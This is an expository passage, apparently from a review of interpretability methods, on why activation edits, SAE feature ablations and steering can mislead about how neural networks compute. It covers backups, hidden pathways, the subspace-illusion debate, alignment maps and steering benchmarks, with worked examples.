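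Removing many features together can also look like a null result, because their effects can partly cancel. As Tiwari and colleagues removed more of the features that ranked high on both lists, the share of flipped answers rose to 31% at 96 features and then fell to 10% at 126. The last 30 features pushed the answer in the opposite direction, so removing them cancelled part of the change.

Counting flips also misses some effects. In one test, 86 of the 90 flips went from True to False, so the edit mostly pushed answers towards False. It could hardly flip an answer that was already False, however much the model relied on those features. For statements the model already answered False, the change in the gap between the two scores would be a better measure.

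### One concept spread over several features and layers

An SAE can also divide a concept among features that respond to it in different contexts, which Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, call feature sharding. The features have nearly the same direction, so they affect the network in nearly the same way, but they are active on different inputs. A bird classifier might have one feature for blue feathers on a perched bird and another for blue feathers on a bird in flight. Turning off the "perched" feature would not change how the classifier responds to a photograph of a flying blue jay, because that feature's value is already zero there. The edit would have no effect because it missed the active feature, not because the network compensated for it.

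Zhang and Wang give an example from Pythia-160M, a small language model. One feature was active 316 times, on words such as "the", and another 57 times, on possessives such as "whose". They were active together only seven times. Zhang and Wang then added each feature's direction to the activation in places where neither feature was naturally active. Both edits raised the score of the same next word, by 0.56 and 0.61.

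They also looked for near-duplicates in more than 600 SAEs, ranking each SAE's features by their average share of the total activation. In the typical SAE, features in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature. These are probably the features researchers notice and edit. Among pairs with similar directions, 21.5% were active at largely separate positions, as sharding would predict. In another 15.3%, one feature was active mostly where the other was. These figures measure when features are active, not how often such pairs have the same effect on the output.

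The same information can also appear in several layers. A transformer layer adds to the activation it receives instead of replacing it, so much of what one layer contains is still present several layers later. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, tested what this means for edits at more than one layer. They replaced the activations at four layers of Pythia-1.4B with SAE reconstructions and computed

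interaction = (damage from replacing all four) − (sum of the damage from replacing each one alone)

With ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the interaction was well below zero, especially when few features could be active at once. The joint damage was much smaller than the sum of the damage from each layer alone, so tests on single layers predicted the combined effect poorly. Training each later SAE only on what an earlier layer could not predict moved the interaction closer to zero in most settings.

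They also removed features linked to a concept from seven layers of Gemma-2-9B and measured how selectively this changed a classifier for that concept. With ordinary SAEs, removing the top n features across all seven layers combined scored 0.121, while removing the top n from each layer scored 0.220. This fits the idea that one layer can make up for another, but the larger edit also removed seven times as many features. A fairer test would remove the same total number of features and vary only how many layers they came from.

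### What makes a null result informative

A convincing null result requires removing the likely backups along with the feature. Gong and colleagues find candidate backups by measuring each component's effect before and after removing the main components, then ranking components by how much their effect grows. In the example with b at 0.5, the effect of removing b grows from 0 to 0.5 once a is gone, while the effect of removing c stays at 0. In GPT-2 small, this ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, versus 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads instead did similar damage but lowered the AUROC to about 0.40, so the ranking depends on removing the right components first. Evidence from other tasks is weaker. The growth in effect correlated positively with separately measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the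 average correlation was only 0.12.

The edit should also cover later layers, which may otherwise recover the concept from other positions in the text or image. Li and colleagues did this when they edited Othello-GPT's representation of the board. Elazar and colleagues instead edited BERT's final activations, so no later layer could recover the concept.

A positive control shows that the experiment could have detected an effect. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) tested Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. Removing all 18 attention heads in one layer left the model's score for predicting the effects of genetic changes exactly the same, although that layer had looked the most informative. Removing 20 random heads lowered the score significantly, so the score could reflect damage from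 lost heads. But a faulty edit would also leave the score exactly the same, and the random-head test doesn't rule out a fault specific to that layer. Checking that the layer's output had changed would rule it out.

The researcher should also state the smallest effect that the experiment could detect. Sharma tested eight features on 50 patches each and saw no changed predictions in 400 trials. If the trials were independent, this would rule out an average rate of change above about 0.75% with 95% confidence. For any one feature, with only 50 trials, the limit is about 6%. If removing a feature changed one prediction in 50 on average, a test on 50 patches would still have a 36% chance of showing no changes.

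## If the output changes, does the model normally work that way?

An edit that changes the output proves that the edited activation can cause the change. Researchers often also conclude that it causes the same behaviour in ordinary runs. Critics deny that this follows, because the edit may have put the network in a state that no ordinary input produces, and later layers may respond to that state in a way they otherwise never do.

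Let

y = a + 10 × ReLU(b − 3)

and suppose that b lies between 0 and 2 on every real input. Then b − 3 is always negative, so in ordinary runs the second term is 0 and y equals a. If a researcher sets b to 5, the second term becomes 10 × 2 and the output rises by 20. Now suppose that b also tracks blue feathers, with a value of 0 for a grey bird and 2 for a blue jay. A probe could read the concept from b, and steering with b would change the output, but the network would never have used b to produce an answer.

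The term 10 × ReLU(b − 3) is a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is active only for off-distribution activations. This is a problem when a researcher cites the edit as evidence of how the network normally works, but not when an engineer only wants to control y.

### How edits leave the natural range

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues call an edited activation divergent if it lies outside the set of activations that real inputs of the intended class produce. For example, if an edit is meant to turn a grey bird into a blue one, the edited activation is divergent if no real picture of a blue bird could have produced it.

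A swap copies part of one natural activation into another, and the result may not be natural even though each number in it is. Suppose the natural activations of one class fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that boxes with sides parallel to the axes are the only convex shapes (those without dents or holes) that swaps can never leave.

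They found divergence in three common kinds of edit to language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and swapping activations along directions found by a version of distributed alignment search. In each case, the edited activations were farther from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. They stress that this doesn't make the methods, or the conclusions drawn from them, wrong.

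Some divergence from natural activations is harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, any change v for which Wv = 0 leaves the result the same, however unnatural the new activation is. A later layer may also respond only to whether a number is positive, in which case replacing a 2 with a 5 would not affect the output, even though it might create a combination that never occurs naturally.

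Harmful divergence opens a hidden pathway. In one of the paper's examples, an activation of four numbers feeds three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the units add up to more than zero and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. The edit adds the average A activation minus the average B activation, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B activation.

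| Activation | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| First A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| First B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Second B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to "A", as intended. The first works through u₃, which is zero for every natural activation, while the second works through u₁, which the network uses to recognise one of the A inputs. The same edit can therefore work through a pathway the network normally uses on one input and through a normally inactive pathway on another.

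Grant and colleagues suggest moving the edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations and checking whether the effect survives. It doesn't survive here, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused the effect. However, the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the midpoint between the two A activations, which also has a sum of 0. In this example the check would reject any edit that landed there, so it is too strict.

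An edit can also pass every test a researcher runs and still change the answer in other contexts, which the paper calls a dormant behavioural change. Suppose the network has a third class, C, with a score of u₃ + v − 1, where v depends on the context. After the edit to the first B activation, u₃ is 0.5, so C scores v − 0.5, while A scores 0.25. The network therefore answers "C" instead of "A" once v passes 0.75. In ordinary runs u₃ is 0, and C wins only if v is above 1.25. A researcher who tested only contexts with v below 0.75 would miss the change.

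The proposed remedy changes how distributed alignment search learns its directions. It adds a second term to the quantity that the search minimises:

loss = (error in the edited network's answers) + ε × (distance from the edited activation to a natural target)

The target is the average of natural activations in which the causal model's variables have the values the swap is meant to produce. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small values of ε brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. On artificial data with ten classes, training on a version of the distance term alone reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Directions learned this way worked better on classes left out of training. Across 30 trained alignments, divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on those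 left-out classes.

Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. In the opening example, setting b to 3.5 is much less extreme than setting it to 5, but it still adds 5 to the output.

### The subspace illusion

A swap can open a hidden pathway even when the source value comes from an ordinary run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that turns an input x into three numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and computes

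y = 0h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃

so that the output always equals the input. The third number, h₃, carries the input to the output. The first, h₁, also varies with the input but is disconnected, because it has no effect on the output. The second, h₂, is dormant: it could affect the output, but it is 0 on every input.

Take a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, with activations (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping h₁ alone leaves the output at 1, and so does swapping h₂ alone. But a swap along the direction halfway between them, d = (0.71, 0.71, 0), gives

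h′ = (1, 0, 1) + (3.54 − 0.71) × (0.71, 0.71, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the swap had replaced the input. The disconnected h₁ supplies the difference between the two runs, and the dormant h₂ turns it into an effect on the output. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the network passes its input along d.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as one in which John gives a drink to Mary. To predict "Mary", the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this task, but the researchers still used distributed alignment search to look for a direction there that stores the position. They also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

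They then repeated each swap after deleting the disconnected part of the direction, and also swapped the whole activation. In the table, "preference removed" is the share of the model's preference for the correct name that the swap eliminated. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the researchers swapped | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
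| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, disconnected part deleted | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, disconnected part deleted | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and swapping all of the MLP's activations at once makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name. The residual-stream direction has neither problem. The researchers also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so such a direction need not reflect anything the MLP has learned. They recommend searching in the residual stream, which earlier layers cannot bypass, and testing a direction by more than its effect on the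 final answer.

### The reply

Several of the researchers who developed distributed alignment search reject the word "illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, show that deleting the disconnected part can make a good direction fail too. In the example network, both sides agree that h₃ carries the input. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), contains a part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), that has no effect on the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Deleting that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along what remains has a fifth of the original effect, raising the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

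The size of this loss depends on whether one rescales the remaining direction. Wu and colleagues left it at its reduced length. If they had rescaled it to length one, as the swap formula requires, the output would have been 5 again. The suspect direction, (0.71, 0.71, 0), would also give 5 with rescaling, and without rescaling it keeps 40% of its effect, more than h₃ does. Either way, the test cannot distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network, because the output depends on a single combination, 2h₂ + h₃. The MLP in GPT-2 has 768 outputs, so the test can distinguish more there.

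Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. They regard a swap that flips 4% of answers as a failure to find any relevant structure. The swap removes 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, but this figure can mislead, because lowering that name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half of the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal like this one, so removing nearly half of the preference through a single component is a large effect. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, which changed the facts that a model recalled, because it tested each direction on the same pair of facts used to learn it.

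The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues searched GPT-2 themselves, a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 70%, while the best direction in the MLP reached 4%. They disagree about what it means when a swap succeeds along a partly disconnected direction. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two directions that both carry the position and normally cancel out. The swap would then change the activation along only one of them, and that direction would be a real part of the mechanism. They think this unlikely, because they expect every MLP between two communicating parts of a network to contain partly disconnected directions along which a swap succeeds. Wu and colleagues consider such directions an ordinary feature of how networks represent their inputs. They argue that natural activations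 vary along many directions and that there is no reason for later layers to respond to all of them.

### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

Neither side could check its view against a network whose hidden pathways were known. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made this possible by planting pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit worked like ReLU(b − 3), with a threshold just above the highest value that any prompt in the experiment produced, so it had no effect in ordinary runs. The models chose between "is" and "are" or between "he" and "she". If an edit produced the intended answer, the researchers switched off the planted units. If the answer then changed back, the edit had worked through the wrong mechanism.

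Measuring the distance between edited and natural activations did not expose these cases. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, where guessing would give 0.5, so the edits that relied on planted pathways tended to be closer to natural activations than the legitimate ones. Liu and Chen suggest that with a planted unit, a small change to the activation is enough to change the decision, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

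Their alternative looks at the layers after the edit. It restricts every later MLP neuron to the range of values it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears:

hidden-pathway contribution = (preference lost after restricting the neurons) ÷ (typical preference in an ordinary run)

In the opening example, ReLU(b − 3) is always 0 in ordinary runs, so holding it at 0 removes all of the added 20. The measure identified edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its own range and only the combination was unnatural, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A variant that also considers combinations did better in most cases, but no method was reliable in every case.

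Searching for a direction by its effect on the output made the problem worse. On the pronoun task, in a model with planted pathways of the easily detected kind, 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. A high score on swaps is therefore poor evidence of how the model normally works if the search could pick any direction that worked.

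Planted pathways show that a successful edit can depend on neurons outside their normal range, but not how often this happens. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful edits of the usual kinds depended on such neurons. Liu and Chen also ran the search with the strongest natural directions excluded, where any success might look suspicious. In Pythia-6.9B, they excluded one such direction and the one the ordinary search had found, and none of the search's 2,232 successes depended on out-of-range neurons. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that real signals can extend over more directions than expected. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of the successes on the "is" or "are" task depended on out-of-range neurons.

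These rates cover only the pathways that the measure can detect. In a positive control, it detected 80% to 94% of the edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism by pushing individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that did so through unnatural combinations of activations. Such combinations could be common in ordinary models without appearing in these results.

### Alignment maps that can fit any network

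Distributed alignment search recodes activations with a rotation, but the theory of causal abstraction allows any reversible way of recoding them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on this recoding, which they call the alignment map, a researcher can match any network to any causal model. The proof rests on five assumptions:

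- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are.
- Different inputs always give different activations, in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that would produce each possible output.
- The order of steps in the causal model can fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network gives the correct answers on the task.

The second and third assumptions explain why the result holds. Every input has its own activation, so a flexible enough map can identify the base and source inputs exactly. Since each output has at least one activation that produces it, the map can then supply one that gives the answer the causal model predicts. The map itself performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

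Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps to match language models from the Pythia family to a causal model of the task with the two names. Nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In a small network with random weights, nonlinear maps reached more than 80% on a version of the earlier task of comparing two pairs. These networks violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem does not cover these experiments. But accuracy stayed near 50% with every map for one causal model, which copies the first item and computes the answer from there. The researchers think their maps were not powerful enough for it.

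Linear maps, such as rotations, came close to a perfect match on the name task only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. A rotation cannot look up the answer for each input, so a high score depends more on how the network organises its information. But a rotation can miss a concept that the network represents along a curve. A more flexible map might find the concept, but it might also do the computation itself. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be, and the same problem arises with powerful probes.

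The theorem doesn't guarantee that a map learned from limited data will work on new inputs, so testing on new inputs is a useful safeguard. But the perfect scores on random models came from examples held out of training, so this test isn't enough. A researcher can also run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the search scores just as well on the random copy, the score is not evidence of anything the network learned. *Parasite Features* (2026) continues the theoretical work on causal abstractions that hold through spurious pathways.

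### How defenders answer

Researchers who rely on an edit only need evidence that this particular edit did not depend on a hidden pathway, and the simplest approach is to keep the edit small. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared three kinds of edit to Google's Gemma 3 with the natural variation over 3,000 trials. The edited activations were between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long as the originals, which is within the range of 0.90 to 1.11 that covered 90% of natural pairs. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point the same way, was above 0.99. The edits disturbed activations about equally at different positions in the text but affected the answer at only one, so general disruption is a poor explanation for the effect.

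This is good evidence against gross damage but weaker evidence against a hidden pathway. The cosine similarity for natural pairs was usually between 0.997 and 1, so an edit with a similarity of 0.991 would be small but still unusual. In Liu and Chen's experiments, edits that stayed close to natural activations still triggered the planted pathways.

Increasing an edit gradually can reveal more than testing a single strength. In the opening example, raising b from 2 to 3 has no effect, raising it to 4 adds 10, and raising it to 5 adds 20. If the network uses b in ordinary runs, the effect should appear while b is still within its natural range. A smooth rise that begins there is good evidence of ordinary use, but an effect that appears only at high strength is a warning sign.

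In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found that warning sign in two language models. In one model, the steering vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural change between the two conditions and produced 54% of a reference effect. In the other, it was 26 times as long and produced 82%. Steering by a natural amount had little effect. Replacing the activation at one layer with the natural target activation gave less than 2% of the gain from replacing it at all the remaining layers. Steering therefore worked in these models without recreating the state that the model normally reaches at that layer.

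Another answer is to keep the whole activation, not just its size, within the observed range. If natural activations lie on a circle, a straight line between two of them passes through the empty middle. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations along the curved surface, or manifold, on which the natural ones lie. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compared the two approaches on a language model's predictions about distributions with different averages. Steering in a straight line gave predictions that didn't match the intended distribution, while following the curve kept them much closer. But the researcher has to estimate the curve from samples, so an edit can follow it and still create a rare combination.

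Researchers can also check one kind of edit against another. In the opening example, steering b to 5 changes the output, but setting b to zero does nothing, and neither does swapping in its value from any real input. This disagreement shows that steering used a hidden pathway. If removal weakens a behaviour, a swap moves it towards the source input's answer, and mild steering changes it in the predicted way, one hidden pathway is unlikely to explain all three results. Agreement is less convincing when researchers chose the activation direction for its effect on swaps. A failed removal may only mean that the network has a backup.

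The best way to find out is to predict what the network does when nobody edits it. Sofroniew and colleagues did this by using the activity of emotion vectors in ordinary runs to predict how steering would change a model's preferences. But a correlation in ordinary runs can mislead if b rises whenever a does, so the researcher needs real inputs on which b differs and a does not. If y is the same on all of them, the network does not use b on those inputs, even if steering with b can change the output strongly.

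## Was the named concept the only thing edited?

An edit can keep a network in a natural state, change the output as predicted, and still work through something other than the concept it is named for. For example, the edit to "blue feathers" that changed the network's answer from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker may also have weakened a feature for crests. Clark's nutcrackers have no crest, so the answer would be the same whichever change caused it.

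Specificity tests detect side effects only in the behaviours they measure. Stronger edits make the problem worse. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that a more powerful edit may change the target concept more thoroughly but may also cause more unintended changes, and either could explain the change in output.

### How moving one feature moves another

Let d₁ and d₂ be two feature directions of length one, and let a feature's reading be the dot product of the activation h with its direction. The cosine of the angle between them is c = d₁ · d₂. Adding s units of the first direction changes the reading of the second to

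(h + sd₁) · d₂ = h · d₂ + cs

so the second reading moves by cs although nobody meant to touch it.

Suppose "blue feathers" has the direction (1, 0) and "crest" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. For h = (6, 2), the readings are 6 and 5.2. Subtracting 5 units of "blue feathers" leaves (1, 2), with readings of 1 and 2.2, so the edit also lowers the crest reading by 0.6 × 5 = 3.

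Whether this spillover matters depends on how later layers read the activation. A layer that read crests with the weights (0, 1.25) would get 2.5 before and after the edit, because the first coordinate has zero weight. With two features in two dimensions, such weights always exist unless the features' directions are the same or opposite. With more features than dimensions, no set of weights can make the reading of every feature independent of all the others.

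The SAE for the bird classifier has 24,576 features in 768 dimensions, so its features must overlap. By the Welch bound, the squared cosines between one feature and all the others must add up to at least 24,576 ÷ 768 − 1 = 31 on average. If that overlap is spread evenly, each cosine is about 0.036, and moving one feature by 10 moves a typical other reading by only 0.36. A later ReLU can discard many changes that small. A few close neighbours, like the crest in the example, are a bigger problem because their readings move much further.

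*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this geometry predicts how features behave. It used only the SAE's weights to measure how crowded a feature's surroundings are and how close its nearest neighbour is. These measures partly predicted how much steering a feature needed for a fixed effect, with absolute rank correlations of up to 0.546. In Qwen3-8B, they predicted whether a feature responded to steering at all, but not how much steering the responsive features needed.

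### Training features to overlap less

If overlap causes spillover, a researcher can try to train it away. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, added a penalty to the SAE's training objective:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the squared dot products between different features)

In an idealised linear model, there is a proven upper limit on the average gap between the real edit's effect on the output and that of a perfectly isolated edit. The part of the limit that comes from the edit grows with the square of the edit's size and with the average squared cosine similarity between features.

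They then applied the penalty to an SAE with 65,536 features and held the resulting directions fixed. They inserted the SAE halfway through Gemma 2 2B, so that everything the earlier layers computed had to pass through it, and fine-tuned the language model around it on math problems. To test edits, they found 12 features for men's first names and took 30 word problems about men. Whenever the feature for one name became active, they switched it off and turned on the feature for another. This gave 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 cases.

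Without the penalty, the intended new name appeared in 62.2% of the solutions. With the strongest penalty, it appeared in 74.9%, and accuracy on the problems did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that the edits succeeded more often, but the evidence that they changed less of the rest of the solution is weaker. One measure of how much of the original solution survived the edit rose only from 0.763 to 0.773 with the strongest penalty, and it fell to 0.746 and 0.730 with the two milder ones. As Miller and colleagues acknowledge, a character's name also doesn't affect the arithmetic, so keeping the right answer was an easy test.

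The method is less useful for explaining an existing model, because the edits apply to a network that the researchers have retrained to have nearly perpendicular features. The original network may have used its concepts differently.

### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, separately measured hits (changes to the target concept) and spillover (changes to other concepts). They edited BERT, the language model from the removal experiments, as it filled the gap in sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The verb should agree with "boy", so the edit was meant to change whether BERT represented the subject as singular or plural, while leaving the number of "keys" unchanged.

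To check each edit, they trained separate "validation" probes for the two properties, on sentences that had played no part in designing the edits. They also balanced these sentences so that the number of one noun gave no clue to the number of the other. The scores are

completeness = 1 − (distance between the target probe's answer after the edit and the intended answer)

selectivity = 1 − (change in the other probe's answer) ÷ (largest possible change)

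This is not the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang measure with control tasks. For a property with two values, the distance is the difference in the probability of one value. Suppose the researcher makes the subject plural, and the target probe now gives "plural" a probability of 0.9. Completeness is 0.9. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the change is 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 0.75. (For removal, the intended answer is an even split between the values, with the distance rescaled to run from 0 to 1.)

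Reliability combines the two scores as 2CS ÷ (C + S), which is 0.82 here. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0. The table shows each method's scores in BERT's final layer, at the strength that gave that method its highest reliability.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Deletes directions found by repeated linear probes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
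| RLACE | Deletes a small set of directions found together | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Moves the activation across the INLP probes' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Follows a nonlinear probe's gradient in one step | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Follows the gradient in several steps | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Combines several gradient methods | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

The gradient methods resemble the edit that changed the board in Othello-GPT. They usually made the intended change but also heavily disturbed the other noun. They were still the most reliable methods in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep led only in layers 10 to 12. No method was reliable in every layer, so a good score at one layer doesn't show that the method is reliable at another.

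INLP and AlterRep use the same probes, yet their completeness differs by a factor of three. The test may partly explain this difference. Every English sentence has a singular or plural subject, so the validation probes were never trained on activations that lack number. A probe may confidently predict singular or plural for such an activation even if the edit removed the information. Canby and colleagues consider this possibility but attribute the low scores to the idea of erasing a property that every real input has. Under either explanation, the scores are better evidence about replacing one value with another than about removal.

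The selectivity scores also cover only one neighbouring property, so an edit could leave the number of "keys" unchanged and still alter tense or meaning. The trade-off also appears in models other than BERT. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) used the same scores on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. Its new method, HDMI, achieved perfect completeness and was generally more reliable than the other methods, but FGSM disturbed the other property less on one set of sentences.

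### AxBench and the replies

A probe can confirm that an edit changed the right number inside the network, but it doesn't show how the edit affects the text. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on the text in two sizes of Gemma 2. For each test, they took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features and steered the models towards each one. Another language model then rated the answers from 0 to 2 on each of three questions: whether the concept appears, whether the answer still follows the instruction, and whether the writing is fluent.

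The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 ÷ (½ + 1 + ½) = 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the overall score 0, so a method can't score well by forcing the concept into an answer and ruining the rest. For each concept, the researchers chose the best of 14 steering strengths on five instructions and reported the score on another five.

They also measured how well most methods detect the concept in a text. The table shows averages over four layers, two in each model. Fine-tuning has no detection score because it provides no detector.

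| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both purposes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
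| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The two SAE rows are the most informative about labels. Choosing features by how well they detect the concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. The linear probe was also better at detecting the concept than at producing it. With every method, stronger steering made the model follow instructions less well, so part of each edit's effect fell outside the concept.

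Prompting's lead is weak evidence about whether a network uses a feature, because a prompt can change thousands of features at once. The SAE scores also depend on automatically generated labels. Wu and colleagues note that these labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts, and they blame this for at least part of the SAEs' poor performance. A feature with the wrong label would fail the test even if it steered perfectly towards what it represents.

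*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) offers a further explanation. It lists the words that a feature's direction would promote if converted straight into output. An input score measures how well these words match the text that activates the feature, and an output score measures how well they match what the model writes when steered with the feature. Features with high output scores steered much better. Features with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept. People usually name features after the text or images that activate them, so the names describe the input side.

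By 2026 the gap between SAE steering and fine-tuning had narrowed. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to select and label features, and SAE steering then came close to the LoRA result on AxBench, which is still well below prompting's in the original table. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best choice. Features similar to a probe's direction worked about as well, which suggests including several of the features into which the SAE has split a concept.

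The better scores support using SAEs for control more than they support the original feature labels. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also needs labelled data, which SAEs were meant to avoid. If a researcher picks a feature because steering with it produces the concept, then the fact that it does so is no longer an independent test of whether the feature's label is correct.

### One direction with many effects

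Even a well-chosen feature may do different things in different sentences. Miller and colleagues took a feature automatically labeled as being about aquarium capacity and fish populations, and inserted it in place of "Mike" in a word problem. The sentence needed a person's name and the edit supplied something to do with "aqua", so the model wrote about Aquaman. It still reached the right answer of 624.

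Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied this question systematically with their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. Removing an SAE feature with value z and direction d changes the activation by −zd, which points the same way in every context. Later layers combine this change with information from the rest of the sentence.

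Removing a feature that makes a model copy an earlier word lowers the score for that word. If the word is "apple" in one text and "car" in another, the same edit changes the scores for "apple" and "car" by (−1, 0) in the first text and (0, −1) in the second, which are perpendicular.

Hoang and colleagues removed each feature in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed. They then averaged the cosine between the effects over every pair of contexts. A value near 1 means removal always pushes the output in nearly the same direction, and a value of 0 means the effects have no common direction on average. They also tested for other regular patterns, such as effects confined to a few directions.

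One study compared two kinds of feature in Gemma 2 2B, using three types of sparse autoencoder (SAE). "Pointer-like" features were active throughout tasks such as copying a word or applying a rule from the prompt. "Value-like" features helped change the model's stored fact about which country a city is in.

There were 239 pointer-like cases, counting a feature once for each task it was selected for. Only three had a single consistent direction of effect, and another three had effects confined to a few directions. The effects were diffuse in 74 cases and fitted none of these patterns in the other 159. Removing nine of the features together still lowered accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

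Of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data, 25 had a single consistent direction. Depending on the type of sparse autoencoder, between 14% and 36% had some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions.

These counts depend on the thresholds the researchers chose for calling an effect consistent. The measure covers the whole vocabulary, so small changes to irrelevant words can make two effects look less alike than a reader would judge them. The results also come from one layer of one small model.

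A feature's name can be accurate even if the feature's effect varies with context. "Copies the earlier word" correctly predicts both "apple" and "car", but "fruit", which someone might choose after looking at a few examples, predicts only "apple". Likewise, removing "blue feathers" should lower the score for "blue jay" in one photograph and for "indigo bunting" in another. A name is useful if it predicts how the effect changes with context. If it doesn't, the researcher needs separate descriptions of what activates the feature and what the feature does.

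### The case of evaluation awareness

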